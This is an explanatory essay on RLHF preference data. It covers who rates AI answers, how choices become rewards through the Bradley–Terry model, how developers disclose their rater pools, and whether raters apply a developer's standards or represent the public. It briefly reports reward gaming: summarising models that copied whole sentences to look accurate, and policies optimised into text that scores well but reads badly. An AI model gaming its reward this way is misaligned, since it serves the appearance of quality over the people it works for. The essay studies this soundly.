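# Whose values preference data represents: who rates AI answers, and whether rating captures tacit judgement

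## How preference data is made and who supplies it

Preference data records people's judgements of an AI system's answers, most often which of two answers to the same request someone thought better. Developers use it late in building a chatbot. The underlying language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Further training on human judgements then makes it more likely to give answers people approve of. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

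The people who judge AI answers are raters (also called annotators, labellers or crowdworkers), and all the raters behind one dataset make up its rater pool. Pools have often been small, while the systems that learn from them answer questions from a much wider public. Researchers commonly describe the result as alignment with "human preferences" or "human values", which raises the question of which humans they mean. The people whose values the data is supposed to represent are its target population. Another question is how much of what raters know about good answers the data captures when they only pick one.

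### One request, two answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters first wrote sample answers, which the model learned to imitate, and then compared answers that the model had written. Later developers have broadly followed this procedure.

Suppose a user asks for a short note to a colleague whose father has died. The model writes two drafts. Draft A is three plain sentences that mention the father and offer to cover the colleague's shifts. Draft B is longer and smoother, with a reflection on grief that could apply to any death. A rater reads both and picks A.

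When asked why, the rater may say that B sounds hollow and have little to add. Any rule the rater offers, such as keeping the note short or naming the dead person, would accept some dreadful notes and reject some good ones. The rater is using tacit judgement, the ability to judge cases well without being able to fully state the reasons. Developers collect choices largely because of this ability. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize" (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

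Raters do not have to explain their choices, so their reasons usually go unrecorded. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain the request, the candidate answers and a label showing which one the rater preferred.

Developers differ in what they ask raters to do and how they use the results. OpenAI had raters rank four to nine answers at a time because each ranking yields many pairs to compare, from six for four answers to 36 for nine. It dropped ties. Anthropic's raters held a live conversation with the model and chose between two answers at each turn. They could also mark how strongly they preferred one, but Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Meta trained the reward model for Llama 2 to put a wider gap between the scores of two answers when the rater had expressed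 a stronger preference, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what developers have published about this work.

### From a choice to a reward

A computer cannot train directly on "A is better". It needs a number for each answer, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the results of paired contests into scores. Give draft A the reward rA and draft B the reward rB. The probability that a rater chooses A is then the logistic function of the difference:

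P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a one-half probability of being chosen. If 70% of raters would choose A, the odds are 7 to 3, and the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85. If 90% would choose A, the difference is about 2.2, and if all of them would, no finite difference is large enough. The probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding ten to every reward leaves them unchanged. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scale until the sample answers written by raters had an average reward of zero.

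The reward model is a second language model that takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number. In training, each comparison adds a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's actual choice. In the condolence example, d is draft A's reward minus draft B's, and p is the probability of choosing A that d implies. If 70% of choices go to A, the average penalty is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). Its slope with respect to d is p − 0.7, so training moves the reward model toward the lowest penalty, where p equals the 0.7 share that chose A and d is about 0.85.

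The share of raters who choose an answer doesn't distinguish disagreement between raters from indecision within each rater. Seven raters in ten may firmly prefer a plain note while three firmly prefer a polished one, or every rater may waver and pick the plain note seven times in ten. Both cases produce the same log-odds, 0.85. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes the usual assumption that there is one stable probability of preferring one answer to another, and that disagreement among raters is noise around it.

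In practice hardly anyone observes the 70% for a given pair. Ouyang and colleagues had only one rater judge most comparisons, to save money, although their raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time when they measured it. The reward model therefore has to estimate the split from thousands of other comparisons, each with a different request and often a different rater, so its rewards depend on who is in the pool. If raters who like plain notes supplied most of the judgements that resemble this one, the plainer note gets the higher reward.

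The last stage needs no raters. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes an answer to a new request, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the version trained on the sample answers, because optimising too hard for reward produces text that scores well but reads badly. OpenAI used about 33,000 requests to train the reward model and another 31,000, with no human judgements attached, to train the policy against it. A rater's choice about one condolence note can therefore affect answers to requests that no rater ever saw. Some developers skip the reward model in one stage of training. Chalkidis reports that Alibaba first trained Qwen 2 directly on pairs of answers, then used reward models in the next stage.

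Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, in about 85% of comparisons. Bai and colleagues checked whether differences in reward predicted real choices. The predictions of a reward model trained on helpfulness alone followed the logistic curve closely, while those of one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly too close to 50%. The researchers concluded from this that users will prefer the trained model at a predictable rate if the rater pool represents them well.

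### Two pools on record

The two 2022 papers remain the fullest public accounts of who the raters were. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data. It selected them partly by how closely their judgements on a test matched those of its researchers. The demographic table in the appendix of the InstructGPT paper comes from a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 people answered, less than half the team, though writers often cite it as a description of the whole team. With so few respondents, each one accounts for about five percentage points in any figure.

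The respondents were 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other nationalities had one person each. On ethnicity, 53% chose "Southeast Asian". Chalkidis misreads that 53% as the share of raters based in Southeast Asia. The original figure is also odd, because Filipinos are the only Southeast Asian nationality on the list. The table has no row for South Asians, so the Bangladeshi and Indian respondents probably chose the closest option.

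The interests of OpenAI's customers also shaped the data. Most of the requests came from customers trying out its models on its website, and more than 96% of the dataset was in English. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The raters had to guess what these customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues said they kept the team of raters small so that they could communicate closely with it, and they called it "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or be affected by them.

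Anthropic, by contrast, began with American workers on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who held the site's "Masters" qualification. Bai and colleagues had tried the general and international MTurk population and found the data "considerably lower" in quality, though they based this on spot checks, not a systematic study. They then reviewed the most prolific raters, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data so far, and chose which to keep based on the sophistication and variety of their conversations. With others added from Upwork, these raters formed a "select" group of around 30, about half from each site, who received the high-priority tasks. A larger general group from MTurk mostly did "red-teaming", which meant trying to provoke the model into harmful answers and then picking the more harmful of the two.

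The dataset contained about 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 on helpfulness and 44,000 from red-teaming. MTurk workers supplied about 80% of them. They produced more than the Upwork workers partly because MTurk paid by the task and Upwork by the hour, so the payment scheme affected whose judgements filled the dataset.

Surveys of the three groups gave these figures:

| | InstructGPT raters | Anthropic, select group | Anthropic, general group |
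| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey respondents | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Women | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 55 or older | 5% | 0% | 16% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 71% | 64% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |

Each person counts once in the percentages, however many judgements they made. A general worker who did one red-teaming session weighs as much in the last column as one who did fifty. In the select group, each Upwork worker counts as much as each MTurk worker, although the MTurk half produced 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week. Both companies ran their surveys anonymously, which protected the raters but means that nobody can link a rater's background to that rater's choices. Neither survey can therefore show whether, say, older raters judged differently from younger ones.

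### What developers disclose now

Developers published less about their raters after these papers. Chalkidis searched the documents of six families of models for answers to ten questions: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He found nothing further on how OpenAI hired or prepared raters for GPT-4 and its successors. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention "several data work platforms" that engage and manage the workers. In 2023, Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but neither the number of raters nor their demographics. It did describe a test of reading, writing and agreement with its guidelines, though apparently for the people who wrote sample answers. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain" data work, which may or may not include preference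 data. Chalkidis found no information on how raters were selected for Gemma and Qwen.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, write that developers of major models "virtually stopped reporting" on raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. They cite Chalkidis for this, so the two count as one piece of evidence. That evidence seems sound but limited. The decline starts from a low base, since only two of the companies had ever described their raters in detail. The audit stops with GPT-5 in August 2025 and covers only what companies chose to publish. A developer that publishes nothing may have a broader or narrower pool of raters than OpenAI had in 2022. Chalkidis connects the decline in reporting with a shift from research articles, which had to explain a method, to technical reports, which present benchmark results and new capabilities.

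The best description for 2026 comes from Lambert, who writes from the buyers' side of the market. He reports that professional workforces now generate the data for the most popular models. A developer usually goes to a specialist firm, agrees detailed instructions with it, and receives weekly batches of judgements. A small contract might run for six weeks and cost around $500,000, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The firms are short of suitable people. Developers have to book work on mathematical reasoning and coding weeks ahead, which suggests that the scarce raters are those who can follow a proof or check a program. Lambert does not say how many such experts the firms employ, where they live or what other work they do.

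Users supply judgements too. Many applications show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer, and ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked which they prefer. Arena, a public website, lets visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one or call a tie. Some companies train on such votes, while others use them only to compare models. These votes come from people who use the systems, which may not be true of a contractor's staff, but they represent only the users who choose to click.

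Outsiders can check little of this. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. He adds that data firms' default contract terms often forbid buyers to release what they make from the data. The largest recent sets that developers have released for their models are Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Developers also use AI feedback, in which another model compares the answers, and outsiders do not know how much of the judging people still do for the latest models.

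### Few, similar or screened

Critics who call a rater pool narrow may mean that it has few people, that its people are similar, or that the developer screened them for agreement. These problems often occur together, but they harm the data in different ways and need different fixes.

When only a few people supply the ratings, their individual quirks remain in the data. If a rater who supplies 4% of a dataset dislikes exclamation marks, the reward model may learn to score answers containing them lower. Spreading the work over more raters reduces this effect, because their quirks tend to cancel out.

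Adding raters does not make a pool more varied if they come from the same source. If most of a pool consists of white American graduates who do piecework online, doubling its size through the same marketplace will bring in more people like them, and whatever they all fail to notice will stay unnoticed. A more varied pool requires recruiting elsewhere, and where to recruit depends on which differences matter. InstructGPT's survey respondents came from ten countries, which is unusually varied for such a small group, but nearly all had degrees, none was 65 or older, and all earned money by rating text in English.

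Screening can narrow even a large and varied pool of raters if the developer admits only people who already judge as it does. The two 2022 pools differ most on this point, since OpenAI tested candidates for agreement with its researchers and Anthropic did not. When Bai and colleagues later compared the Anthropic raters' choices with their own, the two matched only about 63% of the time. Anthropic's raters were more alike by most demographic measures, but they were freer to disagree with the company.

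It is hard to tell how screening raters affects the data. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second set of raters from the same suppliers without testing them. These raters agreed with one another about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for those who had passed the screening. Selecting people who agreed with the researchers did not, in this case, lead to more agreement among raters, though the gap is small and the paper does not present it as a test of screening. Agreement among raters is also a poor guide to who sets the standard. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that raters' judgements become the "human preferences" that guide training, but a project manager or client often decides which values come first.

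## The view that raters apply the developer's standards

Whether a narrow rater pool is a fault depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three possible roles. Raters may extend the judgement of the system's designers by answering thousands of cases as the designers would if they had time. They may supply evidence that the designers lack, either about the world or about what some community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide how the system should behave.

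When raters and designers disagree, how the designers should respond depends on the raters' role. Suppose the raters call a reply harmful and the designers think it harmless. If the raters' job is extension, they have made a mistake, and the designers can change the label. If the raters supply evidence, the designers have a reason to doubt their own view, though they may still decide that the raters are wrong. If the raters hold authority, the designers have a reason to change the system even if they remain unconvinced, as a citizen has reason to obey a law she would have voted against. Coyne doubts that any single rater could have such authority. He argues that a group might, if the developer drew it at random or made it representative of the population, and had agreed to follow its choices.

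Coyne recommends a different way of running the work for each role:

| Role | Whom to hire | A suitable question | How to check the work | How to combine judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare raters with the designers' labels or with one another | Take the majority |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare raters with one another | Take the majority |
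| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither comparison is suitable | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither comparison is suitable | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

Agreement among raters is a sign of good work only if there is a single answer they should all reach. There is one when they are applying the designers' opinion or checking a fact, such as the correct dose of a drug. Raters who are meant to represent a divided public should disagree, and a developer that removes the dissenters makes its sample less representative.

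The same reasoning applies to combining judgements. Suppose seven raters in ten call a joke offensive. If raters are meant to apply the developer's standards, the other three have probably misread those standards, and the majority label is enough. A majority can also be a good guide to facts, by an argument that goes back to Condorcet. If eleven raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 92% of the time. But if the developer wants to know what a community thinks, it needs to record the seven-to-three split, because the label "offensive" alone omits how many people disagreed.

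Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible, because a developer that screens, coaches and overrules its raters removes the independence that authority requires. He thinks extension and evidence usually conflict too, since raters can't aim at two standards at once. The exception is when the designers want the system to follow an outside standard, such as what its users find offensive, in which case he thinks they should hire people who know that standard.

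### Raters as stand-ins for researchers

OpenAI's early papers describe raters applying the developer's standards fairly plainly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise texts. They explained the task to Scale AI's raters through written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. The raters then picked the best of four options. When the researchers made the same kind of choice, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but they agreed with the raters only 38% of the time on positive sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts.

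The summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the original text. One explanation Ziegler and colleagues offer is that they instructed raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. Some raters also seem to have checked for copying as a shortcut to judging accuracy.

OpenAI supervised its raters more closely the following year. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) defined their goal as summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments", and hired raters because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. They gave the raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave each rater regular feedback and tracked how often raters and researchers agreed. Raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another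 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

The two papers' percentages can't be compared directly, because guessing succeeds a quarter of the time with four options and half the time with two. On a scale where guessing scores zero and perfect agreement scores one, the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.47 in the first paper and 0.46 in the second. Agreement between raters and researchers on Reddit summaries rose from 0.28 to 0.54. The comparison is still rough, since the models and the choice of posts also changed, but it suggests that close supervision can get raters to agree with researchers about as much as researchers agree with each other. "The developer's standard" also seems less definite than it sounds, since the people who set it gave different answers about a quarter of the time.

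With InstructGPT, OpenAI applied this approach to almost any request a customer might make. It scored candidates on four things:

- how often they agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings;
- how often they agreed with researchers' rankings of answers;
- how well they answered delicate requests themselves, which researchers graded from 1 to 7;
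- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

OpenAI used soft cutoffs of 75% for both kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, then made the final choice subjectively. The successful candidates went through training, received written instructions for each task and could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

For the final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to value truth and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases, but to prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. When the same team rated answers for the training data, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first. The order of priorities in the data was therefore OpenAI's decision and is little evidence of the raters' own values.

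Ouyang and colleagues accepted this description of their work. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. Coyne cites the passage as a clear case of extension. In the original, though, it is second in a list of influences, after the raters' own preferences and before those of the customers who wrote the requests. Ouyang and colleagues also said they were not claiming that any of these groups was the right source. They were only describing their method, so the argument that extension is a good arrangement needs other support.

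### The case for one standard

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had faced a similar choice when they hired people to label text. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, in which raters report their own view, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply a view that someone else has written into a guideline. A researcher studying what people regard as hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider both legitimate and object mainly to datasets whose makers never chose between them, because the labels neither capture the range of opinion properly nor reflect one opinion consistently.

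They ran an experiment to show the difference. Sixty raters, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third group answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

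| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with zero meaning chance-level agreement and one meaning perfect agreement. The raters giving their personal view would have agreed on about two-thirds of the posts by chance, which is why their 74% agreement gives such a low kappa. Detailed guidelines produced far more agreement, but asking about "criteria" with only a short definition made no noticeable difference. A developer that wants raters to apply its standard therefore has to write it out at some length.

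A written standard also helps the developer check why raters disagree. When two raters disagree about a prescriptive label, either one of them has misapplied the guideline or the guideline is unclear, and the developer can find out which and fix the problem. Disagreement in descriptive labelling is harder to interpret because it may reflect a real difference of opinion or a rater not paying attention.

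Another argument for this view is accountability. Coyne observes that extension leaves responsibility with the developer, while the other two roles give the developer some grounds for saying it was right not to interfere. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, a company that wrote the standard can't blame experts or the public for choosing it. Röttger and colleagues add that people can read, challenge and reject a belief that appears in a guideline. The public can do this only if the company publishes its guidelines. OpenAI printed long extracts from the InstructGPT instructions and linked to the full text, but Chalkidis's audit found nothing comparable on how OpenAI prepared raters for GPT-4 and later models. A company that keeps its guidelines private is still responsible for them, but outsiders can't tell whether the guidelines were any good or whether raters followed them.

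The simplest argument is that a company may decide what its own product sounds like. It has a reputation to protect and perhaps, Coyne suggests, an interest in its own speech. If OpenAI wants its model to write short, plain condolence notes, nobody has a strong claim to overrule it, even if most people would prefer more elaborate ones. Coyne gives this argument considerable weight for style and helpfulness and much less for other matters.

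If these arguments are right, an unrepresentative pool of raters is not a flaw. Coyne says that under extension, worries about representation are "simply misplaced", and that we should expect the pool to lean towards people who resemble the designers. The pool does not have to lean that way, as InstructGPT's mostly non-American respondents show. A rater in Dhaka can apply a San Francisco company's rule if the rule is clear.

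A test by Ouyang and colleagues fits this view. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tried to predict the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. The drop would be small if all the raters were applying the same standard, but it would also be small if people hired through the same two firms had similar tastes, so the test can't show which explanation is right.

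### Mixed roles and unclear instructions

Coyne argues that developers often defeat their own purpose by giving raters one role and then choosing or managing them as if they had another. He cites the hiring test for InstructGPT. OpenAI wanted raters to follow its researchers, yet it also asked candidates how well they could recognise speech that would upset particular groups. That question makes sense only if the candidates know things the researchers don't.

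OpenAI could reply with Coyne's own exception. Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who were "sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups", so the company's standard referred to other people's standards, and raters who understood those groups would apply it better. The way the test was marked is harder to defend, because the researchers' own labels were the answer key. A candidate who noticed an insult that the researchers had missed would have lost marks.

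Vague instructions can also cause self-defeat, a problem Coyne calls fragmentation. If raters are told to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may follow what she takes to be company policy, another his own conscience and another what he thinks most people believe. The reward model then learns from a mixture of these standards. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters agree so little, though he has no measurements to show it. Röttger and colleagues' experiment gives him some support. Raters who were asked whether criteria were met, but given only a short definition, disagreed nearly as much as raters asked for their personal opinion.

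His criticism of InstructGPT is a little unfair, because the sentence he quotes comes from instructions that go on to define and rank its terms. For borderline cases, though, OpenAI still asked for the raters' own preferences, telling them to use their best judgement and consider which answer they would rather receive themselves.

The charge of misattribution concerns what developers tell the public. A company might advertise its system as reflecting the judgement of experts or ordinary people after choosing raters who agreed with it and correcting those who didn't. Coyne compares this to what Rubel, Castro and Pham call "agency laundering", in which responsibility appears to move to the raters while the company keeps control. The charge doesn't count against extension itself, since a developer can answer it by disclosing whose standard it used. The InstructGPT paper did so, and expressly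 denied that the model had been aligned to any broader notion of "human values". The charge has more force against anyone who describes such data as a record of human preferences in general.

### How much discretion raters keep

Even an open and consistent developer can't write a guideline for every case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares raters to judges, who must apply general principles to cases nobody foresaw. But judges give reasons, build precedents and face appeals, while raters usually just pick an answer. Through training, their choices can affect millions of conversations.

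To measure this discretion, Buyl and colleagues used the 21 seed principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that asked members of the public to help choose a chatbot's principles. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which of two answers, if either, each principle favoured. The principles were in consensus when at least one favoured an answer and none favoured the other, in conflict when they favoured different answers, and indifferent when none favoured either. The researchers applied this method to test data from two collections of human comparisons, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University.

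Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. Buyl and colleagues used these pairs to work out which principles raters put first, scoring the principles with the formula that the Bradley–Terry model applies to answers. No principle won every time, but Anthropic's raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and little to helpfulness, obedience or free speech. This is roughly what one would expect from people asked to judge harm.

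Anthropic's raters chose against the consensus in 28.9% of the cases where there was one, although in theory consensus leaves raters nothing to decide. In the Peking University data, raters did so in 14% to 20% of such cases, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or the answer overall. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary.

That word is too strong. The raters had never seen these principles, which the researchers chose afterwards, and Anthropic had deliberately let its raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. A "consensus" may also consist of one principle mildly favouring an answer while the other 20 favour neither, so a rater could have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge which answer, if either, each principle favoured. When Buyl and colleagues had other models choose between the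 answers in the Anthropic data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time, largely because the consensus was based on its own judgements. Some of the raters' 28.9% disagreement with the consensus is therefore probably disagreement with GPT-4o.

Someone who favours extension could even find the figures encouraging. Anthropic gave its raters no guideline to follow, so its data provides little evidence of how well people follow one. If raters have too much discretion, the remedy may be for the developer to treat each disagreement as a reason to improve the guideline, as Röttger and colleagues describe. But more rules will not remove discretion entirely. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles covers more cases but tends to create more conflicts, while narrowing them reduces conflict but leaves more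 cases uncovered.

Buyl and colleagues also found a gap later in training. Reward models trained on the Anthropic data ordered the principles much as the raters had, reversing about 14 to 21% of pairs. The two chatbots trained with those reward models reversed 44 to 71%, slightly more than before the training. This may not tell us much about how the chatbots write, because the test had them choose between finished answers. One of them went against the consensus about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance and suggests that it was bad at the task.

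The view that raters apply the developer's standards can only partly justify using a narrow pool of raters. It matters little who applies a guideline that settles the answer, but when the guidelines don't, raters use their own judgement, and their backgrounds may affect the result. Röttger and colleagues accept this, and recommend a varied group of raters even for prescriptive work, because gaps in the guidelines and unnoticed biases will remain.

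Coyne proposes giving raters a different role for each quality instead of collecting one overall judgement. The developer would decide on tone, perhaps with evidence of what customers like, and knowledgeable raters would check a medicine's dose. The community's views would determine whether repeating words from a popular song is offensive. A representative body would decide whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer, even though the question has a factual answer. Someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict, and Coyne leaves open whether that should be the developer, people with relevant knowledge or representatives of the public.

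## The view that raters should represent the people affected

Coyne's representative body reflects a wider view that raters should stand in for the people a system affects. Two arguments support this view, and writers often conflate them. One treats raters as survey respondents. A developer wants to know what a population thinks a good answer looks like but can't ask everybody, so it asks a sample. The other treats raters as a jury. People who have to live with a system's behaviour have a claim to decide how it behaves, and a small group can decide on their behalf.

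Whether raters are treated as a survey or a jury, they should be ordinary people from many backgrounds, but the two views differ over what the result means. Suppose the raters reject an answer and a larger study later finds that 60% of the public likes it. If the raters were a survey, their result was wrong and the developer should correct the data. If they were a jury, their verdict stands, because they weren't meant to predict public opinion. Discussion among raters would also spoil a survey, which is meant to measure the views people already hold. Jurors are supposed to hear evidence and argue, and by the end they may no longer think as the public does.

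### What a survey needs

Even a random sample can misrepresent a population by chance. If a share p of the population prefers the plain condolence note, the share in a random sample of n people will typically differ from p by about the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With an even split, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points for 40 people, roughly the size of InstructGPT's rating team, and about three points for 1,000 people. Because n is the number of people, however many judgements each one makes, another hundred thousand comparisons from Anthropic's select group of about 30 would have given the company more information about those 30 but little about anyone else.

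A sample can also mislead because it leaves out some kinds of people, and hiring more raters from the same group doesn't fix that. Suppose 40% of a population follows news about AI, and 80% of those people want a chatbot to contradict conspiracy theories, compared with 60% of everyone else. The figure for the whole population is 68%. A pool drawn only from people who follow the news will give about 80%, whether it has 500 members or 50,000. The 12-point error is the share of people missing (60%) times the difference between the two groups (20 points). A developer can give extra weight to under-represented raters, but only for traits that it has recorded and that some raters in the pool have.

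These errors are the reason to want a representative pool, whose make-up matches the target population in stated respects. A developer looking for harms may do better with a diverse pool, which includes many relevant kinds of people whatever their share of the population. If 2% of users belong to a community that recognises a certain phrase as a slur, a random pool of 40 raters has a 45% chance of including none of them. A random pool of 1,000 would include about 20, but their objections would hardly change the overall percentage. One person who recognises the slur and can explain it may be enough to identify the harm, so the developer should recruit from that community well beyond its share. The developer would then have to reweight the pool's percentages before treating them as the public's views.

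### What a jury needs

The developer has to do more to satisfy the jury argument. Coyne thinks the reasons some philosophers give for choosing political representatives by lot help here. He suggests that people recoil from one random stranger having much authority over them, but find it easier to accept in a randomly chosen and representative group. A lottery is attractive here mainly because it gives everyone an equal chance to serve and stops the company or the keenest volunteers from picking the panel, and less because of its accuracy. Weighting is a poor substitute because jurors expect one vote each, whereas a pollster can count a respondent from an underrepresented group as 1.7 people.

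The developer also has to accept the outcome. If it reviews each result before deciding whether to follow it, the raters are only advisers, however carefully they were chosen. One objection is that raters can hardly have authority over a developer that hires them, writes the questions and decides how to count the answers. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies that supervise them, and that a developer could likewise set the rules and then not interfere.

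In Anthropic's 2022 project, Bai and colleagues let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant because they wanted to test training methods, not prescribe definitions. Leaving the definitions to raters suits a survey, but nobody had asked these raters to decide on the public's behalf, and they were American online workers, whose views are a poor guide to anyone else's.

### Why affected people may judge better

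González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a more varied pool of raters should produce more reliable answers as well as fairer ones. They draw on philosophers of science who treat knowledge as something groups produce together. A company looking for its own weaknesses will learn more from staff at every level than from senior managers alone, because no one person knows all of them. Comparing viewpoints also exposes assumptions that people who share them would miss. They write that during the Covid-19 pandemic, social scientists and managers of retirement homes helped to reveal an excessive focus on health and questionable assumptions in the modelling.

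The standpoint argument, which comes from feminist philosophy, adds that people in a weak social position may notice things that those in a strong one overlook, because they know both the dominant view and their own. González Barman and colleagues give the example of primatology, where researchers explained social hierarchies mainly through the behaviour of males until more women entered the field and recognised the active role of females. Similarly, a wheelchair user might be the first to notice that a chatbot's travel advice assumes everyone can climb stairs.

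González Barman and colleagues claim only that marginalised groups "may sometimes" have this advantage. That is enough to justify seeking out more affected raters than a proportional sample would include, but it doesn't make those raters right about every answer or give them the authority of a jury.

They also argue that individual raters needn't be balanced, because balanced answers can emerge from the interaction of people who each take a clear stance. But ordinary RLHF involves very little interaction. Scientists read and criticise one another's work, while raters usually judge alone, so the wheelchair user's objection counts as a single vote with no explanation. The argument applies better to projects where raters explain their choices and someone acts on the explanations.

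A varied pool of raters also needs varied answers to choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* presents a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by raters in five countries. It argues that the answers developers usually ask raters to compare are too alike to reveal the main ways people's values differ around the world. It proposes deliberately generating sets of answers that differ from one another.

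### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco non-profit, tried asking the public for rules instead of judgements of answers. They built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge which of two answers better fits a written principle and then training on those judgements. The list of principles is called the model's "constitution". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list much more easily than raters' choices.

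Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how 1,002 American adults helped write a constitution for an AI model. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, which the survey company couldn't track. It also left out many people, because participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had attracted more junk responses. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but having heard of ChatGPT is a far easier requirement to meet.

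The participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, the same ones that Buyl and colleagues later used to measure raters' discretion. After 30 votes, participants could add statements of their own for others to vote on. They submitted 1,127, and moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and demands that this kind of training couldn't meet, such as reporting illegal activity. The participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives 34, and its two opinion groups add up to 1,094 people, so some of its counts don't match.)

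To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. They scored each statement by estimating the probability that a random member of each group would agree with it, then multiplying the two probabilities. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree, about 76% of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This produced a cutoff of 0.723, so a statement got in only if at least 72% of each group agreed with it.

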